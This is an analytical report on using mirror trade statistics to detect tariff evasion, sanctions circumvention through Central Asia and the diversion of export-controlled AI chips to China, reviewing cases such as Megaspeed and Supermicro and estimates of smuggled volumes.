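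Two checks make an innocent explanation less likely. For products whose imports were all exempt from tariffs, the gap did not rise with the official tax rate. When China cut its tariffs in late 1997, the gap tended to narrow more for products with larger cuts.

But the data were noisy. Even after Fisman and Wei averaged the gaps for products with the same tax rate, the rate explained only 23% to 28% of the variation between the averages. Their estimate describes a tendency across hundreds of products, so an inspector could not have used it to tell whether a particular product's gap came from fraud.

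### When both sides have a reason to lie

Fisman and Wei could treat Hong Kong's figures as roughly true because they were studying a Chinese tax. In trade between China and the United States, companies at both ends have had reasons to misreport. China historically did not refund all the VAT on exported goods, so an exporter could save money by declaring a low value, and an American importer could save on tariffs in the same way. Underreporting by the exporter lowers the mirror gap while underreporting by the importer raises it, so a gap of zero might conceal both.

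Ferrantino, Liu and Wang (2012), in *Evasion Behaviors of Exporters and Importers*, used a model that allows for evasion by both groups. They found strong evidence that exporters under-reported their exports at the Chinese border, and estimated that this avoided $6.5 billion in VAT. The under-reporting helps explain the gap that remained after statisticians had adjusted for Hong Kong.

In 2020, for the first time, China recorded more exports to the United States than the United States recorded imports from China. Clark and Wong (2021), in *Did the U.S. Bilateral Goods Deficit With China Increase or Decrease*, put the total shift in the gap at $88 billion and considered two motives. American tariffs on Chinese goods had risen from an average of 3% in mid-2018 to a peak of 17.5%, which encouraged importers to declare less. The unrefunded VAT on Chinese exports had fallen from nearly 7% to about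 2.5%, which encouraged exporters to declare more.

Comparing data from other trading partners helped separate the motives. The Chinese tax change applied to exports to every country, and China's export figures also shifted relative to its other partners' import figures. The tariffs applied only to Chinese goods, and American import figures shifted mainly relative to China's export figures.

Clark and Wong then compared products before and after the changes, using data from 2012 to 2020. Relative to unaffected products, American import figures fell against Chinese export figures by:

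- 17% for products with the new tariffs only
- 13% for products with a large cut in unrefunded VAT only
- 10% for products with both.

The last result is awkward. If both motives were at work, products with both should have shifted the most, yet they shifted the least.

Clark and Wong attribute $55 billion of the $88 billion to tariff evasion, $12 billion to Chinese tax incentives and $20 billion to other causes. The $55 billion looks high. Their regression treats 2019 and 2020 alike, so the 17% should be the average shift over the two years. Applying it once to the $137 billion of imports with the new tariffs only gives about $25 billion. Applying it twice, as if the gap had widened by 17% each year, gives $55 billion, which may be how they reached their figure. Some of the shift may also have been legal. Low-value parcels could enter the United States duty-free at the time, so higher tariffs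 gave sellers a reason to split up shipments, and American import statistics may have missed many of the parcels.

The timing and the comparison with other countries still support the conclusion that tariff evasion grew. How much it grew is much less certain.

### Goods that disappeared on the way to Central Asia

Sanctions give traders a different reason to lie, because they need to hide the destination. European goods often travel overland through Russia to reach Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. These countries belong to a customs union with Russia, so there are few checks on goods moving between them. A trader can declare an export to Kyrgyzstan and unload the truck in Russia. The European country then records an export that has no matching import in Kyrgyzstan's statistics.

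Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, looked for this in annual product-level data on exports from the EU and the United Kingdom. From 2017 to 2021, the importers' and exporters' figures for a typical product were almost equal. For the three countries, the ratio of recorded imports to recorded exports fell by more than 40 percentage points in 2022 and fell further in 2023. Armenia and Kyrgyzstan had recorded between 89% and 110% of the vehicle parts that European countries reported sending them, but in 2022 they recorded 30%.

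Chupilkin and colleagues tested whether sanctions were the reason by comparing changes across date, destination and product type at once. Relative to recorded exports, imports of goods that could increase Russia's industrial capacity fell about 30% more than imports of unsanctioned goods. For dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, the additional fall was about 18%.

The destinations also fit the explanation. In neighbouring countries outside the customs union, where border officials are more likely to record whether goods have left Russia, the drop was only about 6%. EU trade with India, which has no land border with the customs union, showed no significant increase in missing goods. After the EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023, missing trade in those goods declined relative to other goods.

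However, many goods outside the sanctions disappeared too. Western companies may have voluntarily stopped selling some of them to Russia. The product codes are also broad, so a code on the sanctions list can include permitted goods. The date and route are therefore stronger evidence here than the list of sanctioned products.

Journalists have found large gaps on individual routes. In an analysis of sensitive European goods in May 2023, the Financial Times reported that half of $2 billion worth had gone missing in transit, according to RFE/RL's *EU Goods Worth $1 Billion In Transit Through Russia*. QazMonitor, a Kazakh news site, gives the newspaper's figures for Lithuanian dual-use goods. bne IntelliNews' *Turkey equipping Moscow's war machine, data shows* (2023) reports a later analysis of Turkish exports of high-priority goods, a group of 45 product categories that includes microchips:

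| Exports to Kazakhstan | Exporter's figure ($m) | Kazakhstan's figure ($m) | Share that Kazakhstan recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuanian dual-use goods, 13 months before the invasion | 28 | 9 | 32% |
| Lithuanian dual-use goods, 13 months after it | 84 | 11 | 13% |
| Turkish high-priority goods, year to September 2023 | 66 | 6.1 | 9% |

Kazakhstan was already recording less than a third of these goods from Lithuania before the invasion, so a $19 million gap was normal for the route. The gap's increase to $73 million is the evidence of a new detour. The Turkish figures have no such baseline for Kazakhstan, though Turkey's exports of these goods to Russia and five of its neighbours had roughly tripled in a year.

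All these cases resemble an unmatched shipment in the IAEA's database, except that the economists and journalists could not ask both governments to look up the consignment. None of the studies followed the goods to a buyer in Russia.

### Goods that both sides recorded

A trader can also deliver the goods to Kazakhstan, declare them there, and then sell them to Russia. The exporting country's records then match Kazakhstan's, so there is no mirror gap. The evidence is instead that Kazakhstan's imports and its exports to Russia both rise.

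The microchip trade followed this pattern in 2022. *Kazakhstan Has Become a Pathway for the Supply of Russia's War Machine*, by the investigative journalism network OCCRP, found that Kazakhstan's chip imports rose from $35 million in 2021 to more than $75 million in 2022, while its chip exports to Russia rose from $245,000 to $18 million.

The two routes were about equally important for European goods. Chupilkin and colleagues estimate that around half of the abnormal exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan went missing in transit. *Economic Sanctions and Intermediated Trade*, a shorter paper by Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues (2025), estimates that the two together offset less than 10% of the sanctions' impact, although they replaced more than half of the lost trade for many individual products.

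Brookings' *Transshipments from the EU to Russia* (2024) gives the offset as "at least half", but it counts the rise in exports to Central Asia and the Caucasus from practically every country, including China and Turkey. The lower estimate covers only European goods sent through three countries.

Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, tested whether countries that imported more of an embargoed product from the EU also exported more of it to Russia. Ito found only limited evidence of this and concluded that Russia's switch to other suppliers mattered more. The test would miss goods that vanished in transit, because they never appear as exports from the intermediate country.

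For semiconductors, the largest flows pass through places where neither method works well. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) follows 50 types of goods that the EU, the United States, Britain and Japan consider critical to Russia's war effort. Integrated circuits make up the highest-priority group. Before the war Russia bought these mainly from the Netherlands, at about $20 million a month in 2021. Hong Kong has since become the largest source, although its sales barely replace the Dutch ones. Risinger and colleagues think some of these chips are Western products that Hong Kong traders resold at a higher price. But Hong Kong imports so many chips that the researchers could not separate those that went on to Russia from ordinary trade.

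### When a country stops publishing

Russia stopped publishing detailed customs data after invading Ukraine. Researchers can still use its trading partners' export figures, but these cover only what the partners report. Risinger and colleagues compared these figures with unofficial records of individual Russian imports and found that exporters had reported meaningfully less than those records showed, even after allowing for freight. China and Hong Kong appeared to be two important sources of the difference.

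The missing data can reverse a conclusion. Early in the war, the US Commerce Department estimated that Russia's access to semiconductors had fallen by nearly 70%. Reuters bought Russian customs records from three commercial providers and found that the declared value of semiconductor imports had risen sharply, according to The Moscow Times. Higher prices could explain part of the difference between the two findings, since the same money would have bought fewer chips.

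Some likely intermediaries publish little as well. KSE Institute's *CHP Q2 2026 Report* (2026) had no data for the United Arab Emirates and only partial data for Hong Kong, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam. The institute estimates that its sources still cover 97% to 98% of Russia's imports, but the missing 2% to 3% may include a much larger share of the evasion. In 2023, about 5% of Russia's imports of critical goods came from the Emirates alone.

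### How customs services use mirror analysis

Customs officers have an advantage over economists because they can see the individual declarations behind their own country's total. Suppose China records exporting 5,000 motorcycles to a country that records importing only 3,000, along with an unusually large quantity of motorcycle parts, which have a lower tariff. Officers can't identify a dishonest importer from the gap, but it gives them a reason to look at the companies that import parts from China and open some of their containers.

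The IMF's *The Use of Mirror Data by Customs Administrations* recommends mirror data mainly for choosing which imports to check. *Mirror Analysis and Revenue Fraud* (Cantens 2015) describes a method for the World Customs Organization based on work in two of its member countries. The method covers gaps in quantity and weight as well as value, which can help officers distinguish missing goods from goods with an understated price.

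Mirror analysis is also useful where a customs service can't rely on its own record of past fraud. If officers take bribes from certain importers, those importers will have clean records, and a scoring system trained on those records will keep sending inspectors elsewhere. The partner country's export figures don't depend on those officers. For this reason, *Going beyond analysis of internal data to support customs modernization* compares Gabon's mirror gaps with the fraud its customs officers recorded.

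Customs services could target their inspections much better. *Inspecting less to inspect better* reports that officers in Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Senegal inspected large numbers of containers and generally found fraud in fewer than 3% of cases. A 2017 article in WCO News, the World Customs Organization's magazine, describes a risk-scoring system that selected 20% of transactions for audit and caught about 70% of the known fraud, compared with about 20% for random selection. However, the system combined many kinds of information, and nobody knows how much fraud was in the transactions that officers never examined.

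No published hit rate seems to show how much mirror analysis contributes on its own. *Predicting Customs Fraud Using Machine Learning and Mirror Analysis in Togo* finds that the two methods improve fraud detection, but it tests them together. A customs service could measure the contribution of mirror analysis by inspecting some shipments because of a mirror gap and others at random, then comparing how often officers find fraud in each group.

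### The dispute over illicit-flow estimates

Some researchers have used mirror gaps to estimate how much money leaves developing countries when companies misstate the value of their trade. Global Financial Integrity, a research group in Washington, has published estimates of hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Critics object that ordinary recording differences are counted as fraud in such totals.

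The best-known example is South African gold. In 2016 UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, estimated that exporters had failed to report about $78 billion of gold exports since 2000. South African officials and the mining industry replied that the country had recorded the gold, but mostly in a separate category that did not list the buyers' countries. UNCTAD had compared the imports of South Africa's trading partners with an export series that left out most of the gold.

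The way analysts add up gaps can also produce a large total when there is no evasion. Suppose ten trade routes have no evasion, only random recording errors with a standard deviation of $5 million each. If an analyst adds the gaps with their signs, the errors largely cancel. If the analyst ignores the signs and counts every gap as money moving illegally in one direction or the other, the expected total is about $40 million.

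Defenders of these estimates reply that mirror gaps also miss a lot of fraud. If the buyer and seller agree to use the same false invoice at both borders, the two records match, and smuggled goods may appear in neither. Fraud could therefore exceed the gaps, but the estimates are still unreliable, because the errors that make them too high and too low cancel only if they happen to be the same size.

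Choosing one side's figure doesn't solve the problem either, because both may be wrong. China recorded nearly $22 billion of exports to Kyrgyzstan in one recent year, while Kyrgyzstan recorded only $4.8 billion of imports from China. According to a Foreign Policy Research Institute report quoted by Kharon, a company that sells sanctions-compliance data, both figures are "likely wrong" and the true one probably lies in between.

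The studies of taxes and sanctions avoid most of these objections because they use changes in the gap over time, or differences in the gap between products. A recording rule that adds $1 billion to a gap every year can't explain why the gap doubled in the month after a sanctions law. But an innocent cause may change at the same time as the motive for evasion. A war can disrupt freight routes and delay statistical reports, and a new tariff can prompt companies to legally reorganise their supply chains. Comparisons with India, or with goods exempt from a tax, help rule out such causes, but only those that would have affected the comparison group too.

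Occasionally, a single gap is persuasive evidence of evasion because almost nothing else could have produced it. In March 2017 Ukraine blockaded the Donbas, a coal region partly controlled by Russian-backed separatists. Fisman, Marcolongo and Wu, in *The Undoing of Economic Sanctions*, found that Russia then reported a sharp rise in imports of Ukrainian anthracite, a type of coal, while Ukraine reported no anthracite exports to Russia. They interpret the gap as coal from the Donbas. Freight charges could not explain large imports matched by zero exports, and Ukraine had no customs officers at the separatists' border with Russia to record the coal.

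## What have trade records shown about diverted AI chips?

No publicly known case of AI chip smuggling seems to have come to light through a mirror gap. Trade records have helped in several cases, but investigators and journalists did not use them the way economists did for Russia. They looked at single shipments with company names attached, or compared one company's imports with the equipment at its sites. Other evidence came from criminal investigations, a customs inspection, tax invoices and a loan filing:

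| Case | Amount | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's GPU exports to Malaysia | $2.74bn in April 2025 | Taiwan's export statistics |
| Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company | About 50,000 GPUs not found at its sites | Customs records naming the importer, and site visits |
| Supermicro servers sold to a company in Thailand | $2.5bn | Criminal investigation |
| Shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia | $13.4m | Records of individual shipments |
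| Servers at Kuala Lumpur airport | $13m | Customs inspection |
| Servers sold by Sharetronic in China | $92m | Chinese tax invoices |
| A server rack in Shanghai | 72 GPUs | Serial number in a loan filing |

These amounts can't be added up. The Malaysian figure is simply trade, and most of the others are allegations.

### The surge in exports to Malaysia

Taiwan exported $2.74 billion worth of GPUs to Malaysia in April 2025, up from about $78 million in April 2023, according to Notebookcheck's *Malaysia GPU imports jump 3,400 percent amid stockpiling and trans-shipment scrutiny*. Exports in the first four months of 2025 came to $6.45 billion, nearly a third more than in all of 2024.

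Many people suspected that some of the chips were going on to China. In March, Fortune (2025) reported that the United States had already asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. Malaysia's trade minister said Washington wanted to be sure that servers did not "suddenly move to another ship". Singapore was investigating possible fraud over servers sent from there to Malaysia, and a Singaporean minister quoted by Fortune (2025) said the government did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination.

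The timing of Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia is weak evidence of diversion. TrendForce, a market research firm, notes that these exports began to rise after the United States restricted sales of advanced GPUs to China, but demand for AI servers was rising in most of the world in those years.

Malaysia had legitimate uses for the chips. Companies were building data centres there, and the Malaysian manufacturer NationGate was assembling Nvidia GPUs into AI servers. It was the only company in Southeast Asia doing so, according to Fortune (2025), and this work had grown from 17% of its revenue in 2023 to 88%. About a third of NationGate's revenue came from Singapore, so some of the GPUs re-exported from Malaysia may also have been ordinary trade.

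Buyers also had a reason to hurry, because the licensing scheme in the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025. Companies that ordered in March or April could not have counted on the US government dropping it.

Later evidence supports parts of both explanations. Megaspeed made most of its Nvidia purchases in the six weeks before the 15 May deadline, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). It imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware in total, so if "most" also holds by value, it bought at least $2.3 billion in those weeks. Some of this went to Indonesia, and some may not have come from Taiwan, but Megaspeed alone could account for a large share of the spring surge. The company ran data centres in Malaysia, and American investigators later suspected it of sending chips to China.

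Some Chinese companies may have used the chips without moving them. According to a Wall Street Journal report described by Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, trained AI models on Nvidia servers there and planned to take the models home. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was looking into the matter.

The surge was a jump in one country's export figures, not a mirror discrepancy, and none of the reports compared it with Malaysia's import figures. Investigators learned from the surge which route to look at, but they could not learn from it which companies had the chips or whether the chips had stayed in Malaysia.

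### Megaspeed's missing GPUs

The Megaspeed case is the closest chip equivalent of a shipper-receiver difference, because someone counted the goods at both ends. Megaspeed was founded in Singapore in 2023 and rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Within three years it was the region's largest buyer of Nvidia hardware. The Chinese technology company Alibaba is a major customer.

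In December 2025 Bloomberg compared customs records of Megaspeed's GPU imports with Nvidia's count of the hardware at the company's sites. The records, which came from Malaysia and Indonesia and were compiled by Big Trade Data, showed that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs by November. Nvidia staff who visited the sites catalogued servers and racks equal to about 86,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by a research group that tracks AI computing, quotes both figures.

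Difference = 136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 GPUs

That is 37% of the imports.

The comparison is closer to material unaccounted for than to a shipper-receiver difference, because it adds up several years of arrivals at one company and subtracts a physical count. Unlike a plant's accounts, it has no record of equipment that Megaspeed sold, returned or moved between countries, and nobody has published a limit of error for it.

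Several innocent explanations could account for part of the 50,000:

- Some chips may have arrived after the count. In November 2025 alone, a delivery of 17,544 or more GB300 chips reached the company in Malaysia, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. If Bloomberg's total included them and Nvidia's visits came earlier, the difference falls to about 32,500.
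- Some may have been in storage. In May 2025 Megaspeed recorded an agreement for 96 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, that would be enough for about 48,000 of the newest GPUs, so the company may have bought chips before it had anywhere to run them.
- Some may have been counted twice. A server that Megaspeed moved from Malaysia to Indonesia could appear as an import in both countries.

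Nvidia told Bloomberg in November 2025 that its visits had found Megaspeed's GPUs where they were supposed to be. In December, it said it had identified "substantially" all of them, including some stored in separate warehouses, but would not say whether the number in the warehouses matched the number missing. Megaspeed said it followed all applicable rules, including American export controls.

The physical count has problems too. Nvidia told American officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware, according to Stanciuc. Nvidia declined to comment.

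The breakdown by model is also hard to reconcile. More than half of the imported GPUs, or at least 68,000, were Blackwells, the generation after the H100 and H200, but Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centres. If the figure of 86,000 comes from the same visits, the sites had over 60,000 fewer Blackwells and over 10,000 more older GPUs than Megaspeed had apparently imported. The overall difference of 50,000 would then understate the number of missing Blackwells, much as errors in opposite directions can partly cancel in a mirror gap. Incomplete customs records could explain the extra older chips.

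### What Nvidia knew about its own sales

Nvidia sells most of its data-centre GPUs through distributors and other companies, as Tom's Hardware notes, so it may not know exactly how many reach a particular customer. Nvidia gave American officials a count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed. Bloomberg found that this count was 50,000 too low, according to Stanciuc.

This difference is closer to a true shipper-receiver difference, with Nvidia's count as the shipper's figure and the import records presumably as the receiver's. It may also explain how Nvidia could say that everything was in place. If its list had only about 86,000 GPUs, its staff could have found every one and still missed another 50,000 that weren't on the list.

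Reuters later obtained internal Megaspeed records, which allow a comparison for a single order. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) carries the Reuters report. In July 2025 Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary recorded an order for 249 GB300 "computing modules" from Aivres, a California company with ownership links to the Chinese server maker Inspur. At $3.2 million each, these were probably complete racks with 72 GPUs. The order resembles the November imports closely:

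| | Order, July 2025 | Imports, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 GPUs | 17,928, if each module is a full rack | At least 17,544 |
| Value | $804m | About $787m |
| Value per GPU | $44,800 | $44,900 |

The number of GPUs and the value both differ by 2.1%, so the imports were very likely most of this order. The remaining 384 GPUs may have arrived later or under another description. However, the two records are not independent, since Megaspeed's customs agent probably copied the value from the supplier's invoice. The comparison suggests that the equipment reached Malaysia, but it does not show where the equipment went afterwards.

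The order also raises a question about Nvidia's controls, because Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month before the order and five months before the imports. In November 2025, however, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it had to cut off Megaspeed and that the government had said no.

Reuters found 110 entries worth $13.3 billion in the internal records. That total includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping deals, so it is not a measure of hardware. An Alibaba-owned company in Singapore, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is often listed as a customer for computing services. One of its agreements covers 2,248 modules, the same number as the H200 servers in one of Megaspeed's purchases, so Megaspeed may have bought those servers for Alibaba to rent. At the time, Chinese companies could generally rent such computing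 power outside China. Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead, who used the equipment or whether anyone obtained the American licences that some of the deals may have needed.

The legal case is still open. The US Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 and requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025, according to TechPowerUp's *U.S. Departments of Commerce and Justice Issue Rare Joint-Statement*. American agents and Singaporean police later searched Megaspeed's premises, and the Justice Department took over what became a criminal investigation. No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported as of 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

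Later that month the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything that American export rules cover, and officials will normally refuse to grant one. The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the department did not state in the rule that any diversion had taken place.

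### The Supermicro indictment

The largest criminal case concerns Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), an American server maker. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged people connected with the company, including a co-founder, with helping to divert servers to China. They allege that the defendants steered $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, and that brokers then sent most of the servers on to China.

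The amount that prosecutors explicitly say reached China is smaller. Epoch AI found only one such figure in the indictment, $510 million of servers in April and May 2025. For the rest, prosecutors argue in the indictment that Company-1 "did not have the capacity to store or use" what it was buying. The reasoning about Megaspeed is similar, because in both cases a buyer took delivery of more equipment than its known sites seemed able to hold.

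Prosecutors also allege that stand-in equipment replaced the real servers during inspections. A physical count works only if inspectors can tell that they are looking at the right machines. At nuclear sites, inspectors use seals and identification numbers to make sure they are checking the right items.

Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reports that Company-1 is based in Bangkok and is central to Thailand's national AI effort. Investigators suspect Alibaba was one of several final customers. Epoch AI thinks Company-1 and Megaspeed are separate companies, and Supermicro says Megaspeed has never been its customer.

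None of the published accounts mentions a mirror gap. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had stopped Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 long before the charges became public, so officials evidently had other information. Gerut (2026) reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that private messages have been important in chip-smuggling cases generally.

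The investigation was still active in December 2026. Prosecutors had sent Nvidia subpoenas for information about Supermicro's products and Megaspeed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe*. They were treating Nvidia as a witness, not a suspect. Supermicro says it is cooperating. The government says it has charged 17 people across six investigations, including this one, with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips.

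### Individual shipments and a seizure

Trade data that describe the goods in individual shipments can also reveal diversion directly. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation that investigates illicit networks, searched Southeast Asian trade data for restricted Nvidia GPUs. It found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

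The average shipment was worth $268,000. An H100 server cost about $245,000 according to Megaspeed's records, so a typical shipment may have contained a single server. An analyst would not notice one server more or less in monthly trade totals. C4ADS could find these shipments without comparing the exporting and importing countries' figures because the trade records named the chips and the companies.

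C4ADS counted only the chips that the documents explicitly named, and says the true volume is almost certainly higher. This seems right, because smugglers have little reason to name a banned chip on a customs form. The method is best at finding traders who were careless or did not think anyone would check. The 50 shipments together were worth about 0.5% of Taiwan's recorded GPU exports to Malaysia in April 2025.

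On 5 June 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport opened a shipment declared as computer components. According to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026), it contained 72 servers with advanced AI chips, worth 52.9 million ringgit (about $13 million) including duties and taxes. The servers had come from one Asian country and were about to leave for another, but the customs department did not name either. It believes a syndicate was using Malaysia to avoid restrictions on direct shipments.

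The officers found the servers by opening the boxes, and nothing in the department's announcement suggests that they were acting on a statistical gap. The shipment was in the airport's free trade zone, so the servers might have left without appearing in Malaysia's import figures. The false description would also have put them under a different product code in any country that recorded them. Malaysia had introduced its own controls on the movement of advanced American chips in 2025, which gave customs officers a reason to look for such goods even in transit.

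### Evidence from inside China

Some of the strongest evidence comes from Chinese documents unrelated to trade. In November 2026 Bloomberg found that two companies had installed Blackwell equipment at a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang. One of them, Shuoyao, had offered a GB300 rack as security for a bank loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million). The loan filing gave the rack's serial number, which Bloomberg looked up in a public warranty database to find the manufacturer (Faisal 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Found in a Shanghai Data Center*).

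The manufacturer was the Taiwanese company Gigabyte, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*. Shuoyao says its ties to Megaspeed are limited to "ordinary commercial cooperation". Megaspeed's largest known orders went to Aivres, so the rack may have reached Shanghai through someone other than Megaspeed. Even if it came from Megaspeed, it would explain only 72 of the 50,000 missing GPUs. But the serial number identifies a specific rack, which trade totals can't do, and an investigator could ask Gigabyte who bought it.

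A larger sale involved Sharetronic, a Chinese company that sells and rents AI servers. It sold 276 Supermicro servers and 32 Dell servers to a subsidiary in Shenzhen for $92 million. Bloomberg found the sale in invoices from China's tax authority, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. Every chip available for those models was subject to American export controls at the time, though the invoices did not show exactly which chips were inside or where Sharetronic had bought the servers.

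C4ADS also searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts. Buying and selling such chips is legal within China, so companies and universities have less reason to hide the chips there than at a border.

### How many chips reached China

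Using much of the public evidence, Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's AI computing capacity. The estimate includes only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rented abroad.

The estimate averages two calculations, one based on chips that allegedly left legitimate supply chains and the other on Chinese grey-market sales. Both use simulations that draw thousands of random values for each uncertain number.

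For the supply side, Epoch AI listed the cases in indictments and news reports. They add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, of which Supermicro accounts for 141,000 and Megaspeed for 111,000. The model assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers went to China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing GPUs. It then reduces the total for inaccurate reporting and increases it for smuggling that nobody noticed. With values from the middle of each range, the calculation looks roughly like this:

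| Step | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Supermicro, 75% of 141,000 | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed, 50% of 111,000 | 55,000 |
| All other cases | 30,000 |
| Total | 191,000 |
| After assuming that 80% of reporting is accurate | 153,000 |
| After assuming that 25% of smuggling is detected | 610,000 |

The full simulation gives a median of 530,000, because it varies all of these numbers at once. The detection rate matters most. The simple calculation would give about 190,000 if investigators and journalists had found 80% of the smuggling, and 1.5 million if they had found 10%. Epoch AI based its 25% detection rate partly on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, since no one has measured the rate for chips.

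The result of the simple calculation also depends on where Megaspeed's missing GPUs went. It would be about 440,000 if they were all in Malaysian warehouses and about 790,000 if they all went to China.

For its market-side estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sold. Reporters had found dozens of dealers, and Epoch used a range of 38 to 150 for 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. For example, 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each would have sold 120,000. Epoch also assumed that dealers handled about 82% of smuggled chips, which would raise that year's total to about 146,000. For 2024 and 2025 together, the full calculation gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

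Averaging the two results makes the estimate look more precise. The top of the interval is about nine or ten times the bottom in each calculation, but only five or six times in the combined estimate. The narrower interval is reasonable if the two calculations have independent errors, as when two plants measure the same cylinder. Here the calculations overlap a little, because five small cases appear in both and some of the servers that reporters saw for sale in China may be ones that prosecutors say came from Supermicro.

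Two earlier estimates are similar to Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. But ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure, and Epoch AI took much of its market model from the think tank, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies.

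None of these estimates uses mirror gaps. In Epoch AI's list of cases, customs data matter mainly for Megaspeed, where they showed how many GPUs arrived and Nvidia's staff reported how many they could find.

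## Could a test on mirror gaps detect diverted accelerators?

A test on China's total chip trade would probably miss even large-scale smuggling. Smugglers may have brought about $8.75 billion of AI chips into China in 2025. If all of those chips added to the yearly mirror gap, the test would have about an 8% chance of raising an alarm, compared with 5% if there had been no smuggling. The chance is higher for a single route, and higher still for a narrow product category, but some ways of smuggling servers leave no gap.

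### Which routes leave a gap

Suppose $60 million of AI servers from Taiwan end up in China. Where they appear in the statistics depends on how they travel and who declares them. The table ignores freight and resale mark-ups:

| Route to China | What customs services record | Predicted gap ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| The exporter names Malaysia, but the servers only change ships there, and nobody declares them in China | Taiwan: export to Malaysia | Taiwan–Malaysia +60 |
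| The same, but the Chinese importer declares them as Taiwanese | Taiwan: export to Malaysia. China: import from Taiwan | Taiwan–Malaysia +60, Taiwan–China −60 |
| A Malaysian company imports them lawfully, then a smuggler takes them to China without papers | Taiwan and Malaysia: matching records | None |
| The same, but the Chinese importer declares them as Malaysian | Matching records, plus a Chinese import from Malaysia | Malaysia–China −60 |
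| The same, but the Chinese importer declares them as Taiwanese | Matching records, plus a Chinese import from Taiwan | Taiwan–China −60 |
| A Malaysian company imports them, then openly re-exports them, and the Chinese importer declares the true origin | Matching records, plus a Malaysian export to China and a Chinese import from Taiwan | Malaysia–China +60, Taiwan–China −60 |
| They go straight to China, and both sides call them ordinary computer parts | Taiwan and China: matching trade in parts | None |
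| They go straight to China, and only the exporter calls them parts | Taiwan: parts. China: computers | Parts +60, computers −60 |
| Nobody declares them anywhere | Nothing | None |

Chips that are lawfully imported and later smuggled onward are a serious problem for the test, because several of the largest known cases seem to fit this pattern. 정 (2026), in *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나*, relays a Financial Times investigation of Megaspeed, whose Malaysian affiliate declared $4.6 billion of imports from the server supplier Aivres in the year from December 2024. The newspaper's sources said many of the chips went on to China. If the exporting countries recorded the same sales, the mirror gap on shipments into Malaysia would be about zero wherever the chips went next.

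Prosecutors say the Supermicro servers also went through an intermediary company in Southeast Asia. The servers were assembled in the United States, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, so an analyst who looked only at Taiwan's exports could have missed them.

False descriptions can hide diverted accelerators just as well. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes an alleged scheme in which workers at American warehouses replaced the Nvidia labels on GPUs with labels for "SANDKYAN", a made-up brand, and the export papers called the GPUs generic computer parts. A GPU on a card belongs under the code for computer parts anyway, so the false description might have fooled a customs officer without changing the product code.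 If the importer in Hong Kong used the same description, both sides would have recorded the same trade in parts.

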